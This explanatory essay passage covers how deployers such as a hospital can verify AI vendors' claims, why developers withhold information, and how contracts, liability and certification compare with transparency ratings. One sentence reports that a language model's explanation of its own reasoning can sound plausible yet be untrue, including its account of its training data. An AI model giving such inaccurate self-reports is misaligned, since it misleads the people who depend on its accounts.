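A deployer can learn a lot about a model without relying on its developer. Suppose the hospital wants to check the claim that its tool omits a prescribed drug from fewer than 1% of summaries. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no omissions in 300 summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%.

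At ten minutes per summary, the checking would take 50 hours. If the hospital were worried about consultations with interpreters, all 300 summaries would have to come from those consultations. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed. Six of the 13 companies in the Index publish no policy for numbering and retiring versions of their models, so a customer may not know when a model has changed.

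Tests like this can show how well the tool works for the hospital's own patients, which no document from the developer can do. They show much less about where the model came from. A model that recites a page of a novel almost certainly learned from a copy of that page, but a model that doesn't recite it may have learned from it too. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning can sound plausible and still be untrue, and its account of its training data should be treated with the same caution.

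### Why do developers withhold information?

The most common reason for withholding information is trade secrets. Google's argument about computing power is more specific than most. The company says that an exact figure, together with details of a model's design and training data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses.

IBM and Writer do publish how much computing power they used, so disclosure is possible. It could harm Google more, though, because its models are probably much larger and more valuable to copy. Google's argument is stronger against publishing several exact figures together than against publishing a rough range or giving the exact figures to an auditor in confidence. Anthropic's standard sentence about proprietary information is harder to assess, because Anthropic doesn't explain what harm a particular answer would cause.

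Security is also a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of how a company protects its models from theft could help a thief. Wan and colleagues reply that the Index team asks for only enough detail to inform readers, with little or no risk to security. They point out that Anthropic and Google both earned the point for this question, although both cite security when they decline to answer others.

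Developers also have legal reasons to withhold information, which they are less likely to mention. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that publishing a model's risks could make a company easier to sue. These motives are understandable, but they give the public little reason to accept the silence. An author whose book is in the training data needs the information because it could support a lawsuit, which is also why the developer wants to withhold it.

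Staff privacy is easier to accommodate. An auditor usually needs to know whether the labellers were suitably trained and fairly paid, but not their names. A developer can describe the labellers as a group or use selective disclosure, and reveal names only in a confidential inspection if there is reason to suspect fraud.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information. IBM and Writer told the Index team that they lack details about how much their customers use their models and what they use them for.

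### Would contracts, liability or certification work better?

One could conclude from these problems that deployers need something stronger than a rating. If the retailer's supplier lied about its training data, a contract could require the supplier to pay for a replacement model, which a high rating would not do.

A rating may also be too weak to deter false claims. Suppose a false claim brings a supplier an extra €50,000 in sales and has a one in ten chance of being discovered. On average, the supplier gains by lying unless discovery would cost it more than €500,000. A slightly lower rating is unlikely to cost that much, but damages and lost customers might. Audits help by making discovery more likely. If they raised the chance to one in two, a penalty of just over €100,000 would be enough.

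Contracts also let a buyer ask about its own concerns, such as the hospital's about patients who need interpreters. But suppliers may insist on confidentiality, and Reed and colleagues add that buyers don't always know what to ask for. A contract binds only the parties to it. Someone who downloads a free model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence gets it "as is", without any warranty.

Liability can give a developer a reason to look for faults even if no customer reads its documents, because the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation often holds the organisation using an AI system responsible for risks it can't understand or control. They suggest that this organisation should keep the main responsibility, but that developers and intermediaries should also answer for risks according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

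Proving who caused the harm is difficult, especially if it came from a combination of choices that were each reasonable. Compensation also arrives after the damage, and fear of being sued may discourage developers from writing down what they know.

With certification, an expert judges the evidence once for everybody, so buyers don't have to. It suits products with a well-defined job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, provides for what Reed and colleagues call, in effect, a driving test for self-driving vehicles. A similar test for software that summarises consultations seems feasible, but one for a general language model that customers use for thousands of purposes would be much harder to design. Certification can also become box-ticking. Reed and colleagues make this criticism of the AI Act, under which a regulator can confirm that a company did its tests and paperwork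 without judging whether either made the system safer.

For a hospital buying a specialised tool, a good contract, its own tests and perhaps a certificate would probably be more useful than any transparency rating. All of them still depend on records, because a court or certifier has to find out what the supplier did. The retailer is in a weaker position. If it downloads a free model from a stranger, it has no warranty and may have nobody it could realistically sue. A rating takes little effort to consult and may be the only help available. But unless the rater says who checked the developer's statements, the retailer should assume that nobody did.
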